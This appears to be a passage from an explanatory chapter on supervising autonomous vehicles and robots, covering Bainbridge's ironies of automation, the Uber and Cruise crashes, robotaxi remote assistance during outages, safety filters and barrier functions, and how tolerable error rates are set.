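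A car at 40 mph covers 17.9 metres a second and needs about 23 metres to stop under hard braking. If a pedestrian steps into its lane 60 metres ahead, the person at the wheel has 37 metres, or about two seconds, to start braking. A warehouse robot might move at 1.5 metres a second and stop within a metre. If a worker kneels in its path ten metres ahead, its supervisor has six seconds to trigger a stop.

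Low speed gives the supervisor more time only if the hazard appears at a distance. If the worker steps out from behind a rack two metres in front of the robot, the supervisor has two thirds of a second to react, which is too little for anyone watching a screen.

Two seconds is usually enough time for an attentive driver to see a pedestrian and brake. Someone supervising driving software has a harder job, because the software will nearly always brake by itself. The supervisor has to notice that it isn't braking, and waiting one second to be sure uses up half the available time. A supervisor who never waited would override the software many times a day when it was about to brake anyway.

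### Bainbridge's ironies

People often fail to use even the time they have. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic explanation, drawing mainly on industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers see the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, which leaves the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", and these tend to be the hardest.

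Operators also lose the skill they need for these tasks. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, but after months of only watching may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a novice does. Yet operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

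A supervisor also lacks a current picture of the situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over has no such preparation and must act on very little information.

Attention also limits human supervision. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can detect problems instead, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails.

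Companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are right, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

People monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails, a tendency usually called automation complacency. It offsets part of the benefit of better software. Suppose a system makes ten dangerous errors a month and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so one gets through. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable but the supervisor then catches only half of the errors, one gets through every two months, which is only a twofold improvement.

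Bainbridge's paper is a short argument without experiments, and it discusses plant operators, who usually had more time to step in than drivers do. Researchers have since found complacency in aviation, air traffic control and other settings. Bainbridge's remedies include automatic alarms, regular periods of manual control and practice in simulators. She also says the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

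### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving software and an operator behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records how the software interpreted the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph.

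| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
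| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified her steady path across the road. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely met people doing so and the company trained them for it.

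At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

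After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would just make the impact less severe. So 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

The operator looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up only about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

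The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The time-budget formula gives a similar figure of roughly 2.6 seconds, since the car was 74 metres from the point of impact when it came out of a curve and needed about 22 metres to stop.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could also have helped, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle,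 the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down a great deal.

Uber had also weakened its human supervision. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager.

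The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Treating the operator's failure as the main cause is defensible, since she chose to watch a show, which is more than a lapse of attention. But Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop watching the road, and it had designed the software to hold back its braking on the assumption that they would keep watching. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which gave her little reason to expect it to fail.

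When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and made the software keep a record of an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

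### What remote staff can and cannot do

A driverless taxi has no operator, only remote staff who help when the software sends a request. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its staff can only offer information, for instance about an unusual road closure. They cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

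At Waymo, the work ranges from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo told the senator in its letter that people answer requests within seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies. Cars also send requests when they are already confident enough to proceed. A high number of requests would therefore not prove that the cars depend heavily on people.

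Message delays matter much more when staff drive a vehicle remotely than when they only advise it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 40 mph travels more than five metres. Motional's vehicles take about 300 milliseconds to send information to staff, and May Mobility's worst case is half a second. Nobody has established a maximum safe delay for remote advice.

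Waymo's ratio of one remote worker to forty-odd cars counts the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or under repair. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress (2026). The two ratios are hard to compare because operators who monitor vehicles can handle far fewer than staff who only answer questions.

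### When many cars ask at once

Staffing based on average demand fails when many cars need help at once. Suppose 3,000 cars each need help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, 25 staff are busy. If the requests are independent, more than 40 staff will rarely be busy at once, so a pool of 70, about what Waymo has on duty, is more than enough.

If the traffic signals go dark and 830 cars in one city all request help at once, the 70 staff can answer 70 cars every 30 seconds. The last car then gets its answer after six minutes, even if no other city needs help. The cars that have moved on soon reach more dark signals and request help again. If each car drives for two minutes between requests, the queue settles at a length that keeps each car standing still for almost four minutes for every two minutes of driving. Answering this one city's 830 initial requests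 within two minutes would take 208 people, about three times the whole pool.

These inputs are invented, but the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 followed a similar pattern, when Waymo cars in the area averaged nearly two long stalls each. In Fortune (2025), self-driving safety specialist Philip Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That is largely right, although the rule that made the cars request confirmation was part of their software.

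More staff would have solved only part of the problem. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot send staff a request for help. Stalled cars were also blocking one another, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. According to the commentary from Stanford CIS, this is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

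Reducing the number of questions is more promising. Waymo decided to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark traffic lights more decisively. During the blackout it also paused the service, told cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available taxis when the staff are overloaded. These measures work best if the company takes them before the streets are jammed.

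Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, cut communications and block roads at once, while ambulances and fire engines need the same streets.

Baidu's Apollo Go taxis had a similar failure in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Cars began stopping at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), which put the local fleet at more than 1,000. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 stopped. Gioino (2026) reported that some stalled on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Police said nobody was injured, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped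 taxis.

The police blamed a "system failure", so the cars probably stopped for a different reason than the many in San Francisco that were waiting for answers. But the passengers still had to queue for help. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that one man spent nearly two hours on a ring road with trucks passing on both sides, and that the car's help line repeatedly hung up on him. Another passenger took 30 minutes to reach a representative, according to a post quoted by Information Age (2026).

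In San Francisco in July 2026, several Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so someone has to get to it through the same traffic jam.

### More decisions than people can review

Scalable oversight, the problem of judging more decisions than people can review, appeared in the 2016 list mainly as a training problem. Overseeing a fleet in service also requires enough staff, with enough time to step in.

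If 3,000 cars each revise their plans ten times a second, the fleet makes 30,000 decisions a second. Seventy people who could each judge one decision every ten seconds would review about one in 4,300 of them. A company can hold back a chatbot's answer until someone has checked it, but a car approaching a pedestrian has to act before anyone could review its decision.

Remote assistance deals with this by letting the car select which decisions to refer to a person. That works only if the car recognises its own uncertainty well. During the blackout, the cars requested help too often. In the original school-bus fault, the software misread the situation with high confidence, and the car drove on without requesting help.

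Reviewing a random sample of decisions does not depend on the car's judgement, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. Suppose the fleet makes a particular error once in every million decisions. Reviewers who see one decision in 4,300 would find the error after about 40 hours on average, by which time the fleet would have made it about 4,300 times. Sampling is therefore useful for finding recurring faults before they do much damage if most of the errors are harmless, but much less useful for an error that usually kills someone.

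Reviewers must also be able to tell a bad decision from a good one. Bainbridge argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether a fast computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. A reviewer can see from a recording that a car passed too close to a cyclist, but not which of the millions of values in its neural network caused this. An automated critic can pick out recordings for review, but it may miss the same faults.

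### Slow decisions

People can still supervise many decisions well. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if the operator could leave a process alone for several minutes while working out what was happening. A remote worker can take that long to decide how a truck parked in a depot should get around a closed road. Staff can also correct a warehouse robot that has put a parcel on the wrong shelf, because the mistake is easy to reverse.

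People can also approve decisions in batches. A farmer might spend five minutes checking a field's boundaries and the planned route before a driverless tractor starts eight hours of work. This is a much better use of attention than watching the tractor all day, but it covers only the hazards that the farmer can see in the plan. It would miss a child who walks into the field at noon, for example.

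Whether a decision is slow, meaning it can safely wait, can also depend on what other machines are doing. A single car at a traffic light that has lost power can usually wait a minute, but if hundreds of cars wait at once with an ambulance behind them, someone may die because of the same delay. An operator who classifies a decision as slow should therefore check that it can still wait when the whole fleet faces it.

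### Nominal supervisors

A more radical proposal is to remove supervisors who have little chance of intervening. Their presence can encourage engineers to leave out automatic protection, as it did at Uber, and can encourage managers to blame the supervisor when something goes wrong. If nobody is at the wheel, engineers have to build a car that can handle emergencies by itself. Armed forces have a similar problem. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft despite having human crews.

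Waymo's record gives this argument some support. The company told Senator Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence that a car can be safe without a supervisor, but it does not show that removing the supervisor made the cars safer, because the comparison is with people driving ordinary cars.

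An attentive operator would probably have saved the woman killed by Uber's car in Tempe, and the second crew member whom Uber had removed might have saved her too. Removing the operator as well, and changing nothing else, would not have. Removing a supervisor helps only if it leads the company to redesign the machine or keep it off the road until the redesign is finished.

Companies can get most of the same benefit by assessing the machine as if its supervisor will catch no errors. If the risk is acceptable on that assumption, an attentive supervisor lowers it further. If it isn't, the company needs evidence that its supervisors catch errors under working conditions. Staged failures could provide some of that evidence, but Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would then stop trusting it.

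Bainbridge argued that systems whose failures develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, because training and alertness are not enough. She concluded that nobody should build such a system if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

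## Separate safety controllers, and when stopping is not safe

The reliable automatic response that Bainbridge called for usually comes from a safety controller, a system simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, which can override the learned controller. The learned controller still does the driving or lifting, and the safety controller steps in only when a proposed movement could cause harm. Control engineers call this arrangement a safety filter. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines it as a supervisory scheme that monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when needed to prevent catastrophic failures. Safety filters are attractive because nobody has to understand the millions of values in the neural network.

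### One cycle of a safety filter

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes a filter that works with any controller, however engineers built or trained it. A typical cycle has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as keeping a car at its present speed.
2. The filter predicts the state that the action would lead to, meaning the car's position and speed a moment later.
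3. It tests whether that state is in the safe set, the states from which the car can still avoid harm.
4. If so, the action passes unchanged. If not, the filter replaces it, usually with the permitted action closest to the proposal.

The safe set has to leave out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car five metres from a wall at 22 mph has not hit the wall, but it can no longer avoid hitting it. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of the field is that an action may break no rule now and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

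### The barrier condition

A common form of the test uses a control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out in detail. Engineers choose a function *h(x)* that measures the safety margin in state *x*. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. In its simplest form, the filter permits only actions that satisfy

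*rate of change of h ≥ −α × h*

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but the less of it is left, the more slowly it must shrink. At the boundary it may not shrink at all, so the machine can't cross.

A car is travelling at 10 metres a second (22 mph) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The margin *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At constant speed, the margin shrinks by 10 metres a second. At half braking it shrinks by 5, and at full braking it stays the same, because the stopping distance then shrinks as fast as the distance to the obstacle. With α at 0.5 per second, the condition works out as follows.

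| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Fastest the margin may shrink | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | Any acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | Holding speed, but not accelerating |
| 20 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | Half braking or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Full braking only |
| 5 m | −5 m | Must grow by 2.5 m/s | Nothing that the brakes can deliver |

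If the learned controller's command is to hold the car's speed, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 50 or 30 metres and replaces it with half braking at 20. Some earlier versions of the method never let the margin shrink, so they would have required full braking even at 50 metres. A larger α lets the car get closer before it has to brake, but it must then brake harder.

In the last row, an obstacle appears inside the stopping distance. No filter could prevent the collision, but full braking would still cut the impact speed from 10 metres a second to about 7.

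For a more complicated machine, engineers can choose a backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and set *h* to the smallest margin the machine would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. Ames and colleagues note that this calculation becomes hard for machines with many moving parts. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the situations in which three designs that rely on backup manoeuvres leave the learned controller alone.

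### Shields and Mobileye's distance rule

A filter attached to a learned policy is often called a shield. It checks each action, whereas constrained learning mostly limits the policy's average safety penalty. *SEO* (2023) describes a shield that uses a car's distance and angle to an obstacle to correct a neural network's steering commands. It models the obstacle as a fixed point, but other road users move, and a car that allowed for everything they might do could not drive at all.

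Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a way round this at Mobileye, which makes driving systems. They pointed out that a car boxed in by traffic can't escape if a neighbour swerves into it, so no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. They aimed instead for a car that never causes one and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They called the approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its rule for following another car is:

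*safe distance = distance covered while reacting + own stopping distance − stopping distance of the car in front*

The rule assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the car behind takes half a second to react, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 metres. If it can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 13 metres.

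These assumptions are partly a matter of policy, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted companies to settle them with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the rule's line between assertive and aggressive driving as depending on what a particular society accepts. Once the numbers are fixed, the rule can be analysed mathematically, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that it prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other.

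A shield usually keeps a machine away from anything it might hit, while Mobileye's rule keeps a car from being at fault in a crash. That guarantee is weaker, but a car in traffic can meet it.

### Separation distance in factories

Factories use a similar calculation to make a robot stop before someone can reach it. The distance has to cover everything that moves in the meantime:

*separation distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances*

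The allowances cover errors in measured positions and how far an arm can reach before a sensor registers it. Engineers commonly assume that people approach at 1.6 metres a second. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and then stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. With allowances of 0.3 metres, it must start responding when the person is about 1.7 metres away. If a slower vision system raised the reaction time to one second, the distance would grow to 3.7 metres, which is more than many warehouse aisles have room for.

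*Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* (2026), a set of slides from an MIT workshop, gives simpler limits for a warehouse robot. The robot must stay further from any person than its braking distance, and it may not exceed 1 metre a second within two metres of someone or 0.5 metres a second within one metre. Braking distance does not include the person's movement, which accounts for more than half of the 1.7 metres in the example above.

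Two international standards govern most of these machines: ISO 10218, revised in 2025, for industrial robots and their installation, and ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks. Both require makers to show that each safety function, such as an emergency stop or detecting people in a truck's path, is reliable enough for the risk. They grade reliability in performance levels from a to e. Functions that protect people from serious injury typically need level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

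It is hard to show that a neural network meets such a figure. A network that classifies ten images a second makes 36 billion classifications in a million hours. Most single errors would do no harm, because the next image would correct them, but a network that overlooks a crouching worker in one image may overlook the same worker in many that follow. The usual methods for estimating how often components fail don't predict this kind of error, which occurs even when the network isn't broken.

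### What the guarantee depends on

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, a safety filter needs up-to-date estimates of the machine's state with justified bounds on their uncertainty, a corrective action that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when its calculation fails. In the braking example, a position estimate that is 0.3 seconds old overstates the gap by three metres. If the sensors miss the obstacle altogether, the filter calculates *h* for an empty road, so *h* stays large and the filter passes every action, even though the mathematical proof is still correct.

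Even a machine with good sensing needs a safe state to go to. For road vehicles, this is usually the minimal risk condition, a stable stop. Despite the name, SAE's definition does not require the risk to be the lowest available.

### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi misjudged where it had hit a pedestrian and then injured her further when it carried out its fallback maneuver. Cruise (2024) published a reconstruction of the crash by the consultancy Exponent.

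The driverless taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against a "do not walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The taxi more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would leave the lane before it arrived. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it only checked whether either would get in the taxi's way.

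| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She landed in the taxi's lane, when the taxi was about 6.5 metres from where it would hit her |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped |
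| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in the rotation of its wheels triggered a stop |
| 8.8 | It came to rest, having dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had begun braking the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman (2024) emphasises this in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* because fast reactions are among the industry's main selling points. Exponent emphasises that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Both points are right, since a human driver would have needed more than a second just to respond.

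A human driver would not have driven on, however. Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly by where the impact was, which it worked out from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The car's own body hid all of the woman except one raised leg from the lidar sensors, and the software located her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was designed to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

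Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Elsewhere, it uses the term "functional insufficiency" for such cases, in which a system behaves as intended but falls short in certain situations. Cruise had five levels of response to malfunctions, from finishing the shift to stopping in the lane, based on how much of the car still worked. None of them covered a fully working car with a person underneath it. A crude check on wheel rotation ended the dragging. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

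Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed their approval before moving at all, and suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

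The woman survived with severe injuries. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Its representatives did not mention the dragging to regulators. They relied on a video, which some officials may not have seen properly because of a poor internet connection. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

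Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles and estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. With the corrected software, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

### Stopped cars and aircraft that cannot stop

Staying put can also be dangerous. According to figures in Exponent's analysis, a driver who meets an unexpected hazard at night takes two to three seconds to respond. At 65 mph, that driver needs about 120 to 150 metres to stop behind a stationary car. The passengers stranded among passing trucks in Wuhan faced this danger. On a freeway, a car with a failed sensor should usually try to reach the shoulder, but a car that may have hit someone should not move. To choose correctly, the software has to detect whether anyone is under or beside the car, which Cruise's software got wrong. A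 safety controller with more than one fallback therefore depends on the difficult perception that engineers wanted to keep out of it.

An aeroplane can't stop the way a car can park at the roadside, because it needs speed to stay in the air. Its fallback has to be a manoeuvre, such as a climb or a holding circle. A light aircraft flying at 50 metres a second and banked at 30 degrees turns in a circle almost 900 metres across, and the safety controller has to check that the whole circle is clear. The aircraft can also circle only until its fuel runs low.

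Aircraft nevertheless provide one of the best examples of a safety controller in service. If the ground-collision system on the F-16 fighter predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The system can be simple because terrain doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. Kerianne Hobbs, who worked on automatic collision avoidance at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, co-wrote *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters.

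### Humanoid robots

Cutting the power with an emergency stop makes an ordinary factory robot safer, but it may make a two-legged robot fall over. A two-legged robot may also fall if it freezes in mid-step with only one foot on the ground. If the centre of mass of a 70 kg robot drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than the kinetic energy of the 400 kg warehouse robot at walking pace. A robot 1.75 metres tall could hit anyone within about that distance of its feet, so the separation distance has to include its height.

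A safer response is for the robot to step back, sit down or kneel before cutting the power. The motors and the balancing software must keep working until the robot is down, so the balancing software becomes part of the safety function. When that software is a learned policy, as is increasingly common in legged robots, the safety function depends on a learned system, even if nobody intended it to.

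Existing standards were not written for robots that have to balance actively, on legs or wheels. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover actively balancing industrial robots. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review, so its requirements can still change. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028. Novanta makes robot components and takes part in the working group.

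In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a legged robot for warehouses and factories that can lift 50 pounds. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robot can work near people without the barriers that earlier models needed. Agility says the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and that a software-based safety control can make it stop or sit down in real time to avoid a collision. The article also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than wheeled robots and a bigger risk to people nearby.

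Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours. This is useful evidence of reliability, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so it is little evidence of how well Digit 5 will avoid a worker who walks up to it. Even 65,000 hours among people without an injury would be far too few to show that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours.

### Should a learned system ever carry a safety function?

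In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman argues that AI must not decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker, because nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation. He wants an independent safety layer that works even when the AI is wrong. According to MarketScale, Bearman is the safety officer of Vecna Robotics, a robot maker, so he has a commercial interest in the question. His argument is still good for wheeled warehouse robots, because stopping them is nearly always safe and a laser scanner can detect an obstacle without identifying it.

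Separate safety controllers are harder to design for homes and hospitals. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, also calls for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. But he gives an example that such layers would struggle to cover, in which a robot pouring from a kettle makes the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. As with the robot that hands a knife to a toddler, a limit on speed or force would not prevent the injury, and keeping the robot away from people would rule out ordinary handovers. The robot also has to locate people to stay out of their zones, and in a cluttered kitchen that may itself require a learned detector.

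A reasonable compromise is to let learned systems add caution but never remove it. A neural network that recognises a child's hand could stop the kettle, but it could not raise the force limit or release the emergency brake. Under this rule, Cruise's software could have kept the taxi still if it suspected at all that someone was underneath, but its doubtful estimate of where the woman was would not have been enough to set the car moving.

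The compromise works only if stopping is safe. A car in a live freeway lane, a drone in flight and a humanoid in mid-step all have to keep moving to reach a safe state, and a simple controller often can't determine where they should go. In those cases, some learned perception or control will have to perform part of the safety function, and its maker should have to show how often it fails, as it would for a brake.

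## How a tolerable error rate is set and tested

Any brake or detector can fail, so someone has to decide what failure rate is tolerable. As with alarms for unfamiliar scenes, a controller that misses fewer real hazards will usually make more unnecessary stops.

### A threshold for stopping

Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *c* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the harm from failing to stop for a real hazard. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, because the stop is wasted only if there is no hazard. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Stopping is therefore the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to:

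*stop when p > c ÷ (c + H)*

Suppose a weeding robot moves along a row of lettuces and cuts whatever it identifies as a weed. Sparing a weed costs the grower 2 cents, and cutting a lettuce costs 20 cents. The robot should hold back when the probability that the plant is a lettuce exceeds 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. At 5% it should cut, because twenty such cuts destroy one lettuce on average, a loss of 20 cents, but remove 19 weeds, which saves 38 cents.

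For a car, a needless stop might cost $1 in delay and discomfort, and failing to stop might cause a death, valued here at $10 million. The car should then stop if the chance that not stopping would cause a death is above about one in 10 million.

A car that followed this figure literally would keep braking unnecessarily. A parked van that might hide a child would be enough to make it brake. Suppose the car assesses the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and the estimated probability of a hazard is above one in 10 million in only 1% of assessments. It would brake 360 times an hour, or once every ten seconds on average.

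The algebra is correct, but its inputs are doubtful. A needless stop costs more than $1 if another car is close behind. If one hard stop in 100,000 causes a rear-end crash that does $1 million of harm, *c* rises to $11 and the threshold rises to about one in 900,000. The probability is hard to verify too, because engineers would need tens of millions of similar scenes to check that hazards the software rates at one in 10 million really are that rare.

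A car can also slow down instead of stopping. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph beside the parked van loses time worth a few cents, and by Monfort and Mueller's estimates it cuts a pedestrian's risk of death in a collision from nearly 10% to 1%. A sensibly designed car takes minor precautions like this when the probability of danger is low and brakes hard only when it is much higher. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was a cruder compromise that in effect treated needless braking as very harmful.

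### Who bears the risk, and what the machine replaces

The formula adds up costs no matter who bears them. A taxi company pays for needless stops, while a pedestrian suffers most of the harm when a vehicle fails to stop when it should. If the company expected to pay only $1 million in damages for a death, it would have a commercial reason to set its threshold ten times as high.

The tolerable error rate also depends on whether the people at risk have consented. A warehouse worker knows that robots are nearby, has had some training and can complain to a manager, though a worker who needs the job has not consented entirely freely. Someone crossing a street has not consented to the risk from driverless cars at all. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a legal principle, which the scholar Anat Lior applies to AI accidents, that whoever creates a risk out of proportion to the risk the victim creates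 should be liable for the harm. The principle fits a car that hits a pedestrian well, since the pedestrian poses almost no risk to the car's passengers.

A higher error rate is also tolerable where an operator can keep people away. If a tractor's software overlooks one person in 1,000 and one stranger enters the field each year, the tractor might run for centuries before missing anybody. On a street where 100 people passed every hour, the same software would miss one about every ten hours.

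Errors are also easier to accept if someone can undo them, so nobody needs to prove that a robot puts a parcel on the wrong shelf less than once in a million hours.

The tolerable error rate also depends on what the machine replaces. Fraade-Blanar argues in *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* that driverless vehicles must be at least as safe as the public expects conventional ones to be. A mine-clearing robot that sets off one mine in 50 may be very welcome, because otherwise a person would have to do the work with a probe. But people may forgive a machine less readily than a person for the same mistake, so matching the human error rate may not be enough to win acceptance.

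### Three formal targets

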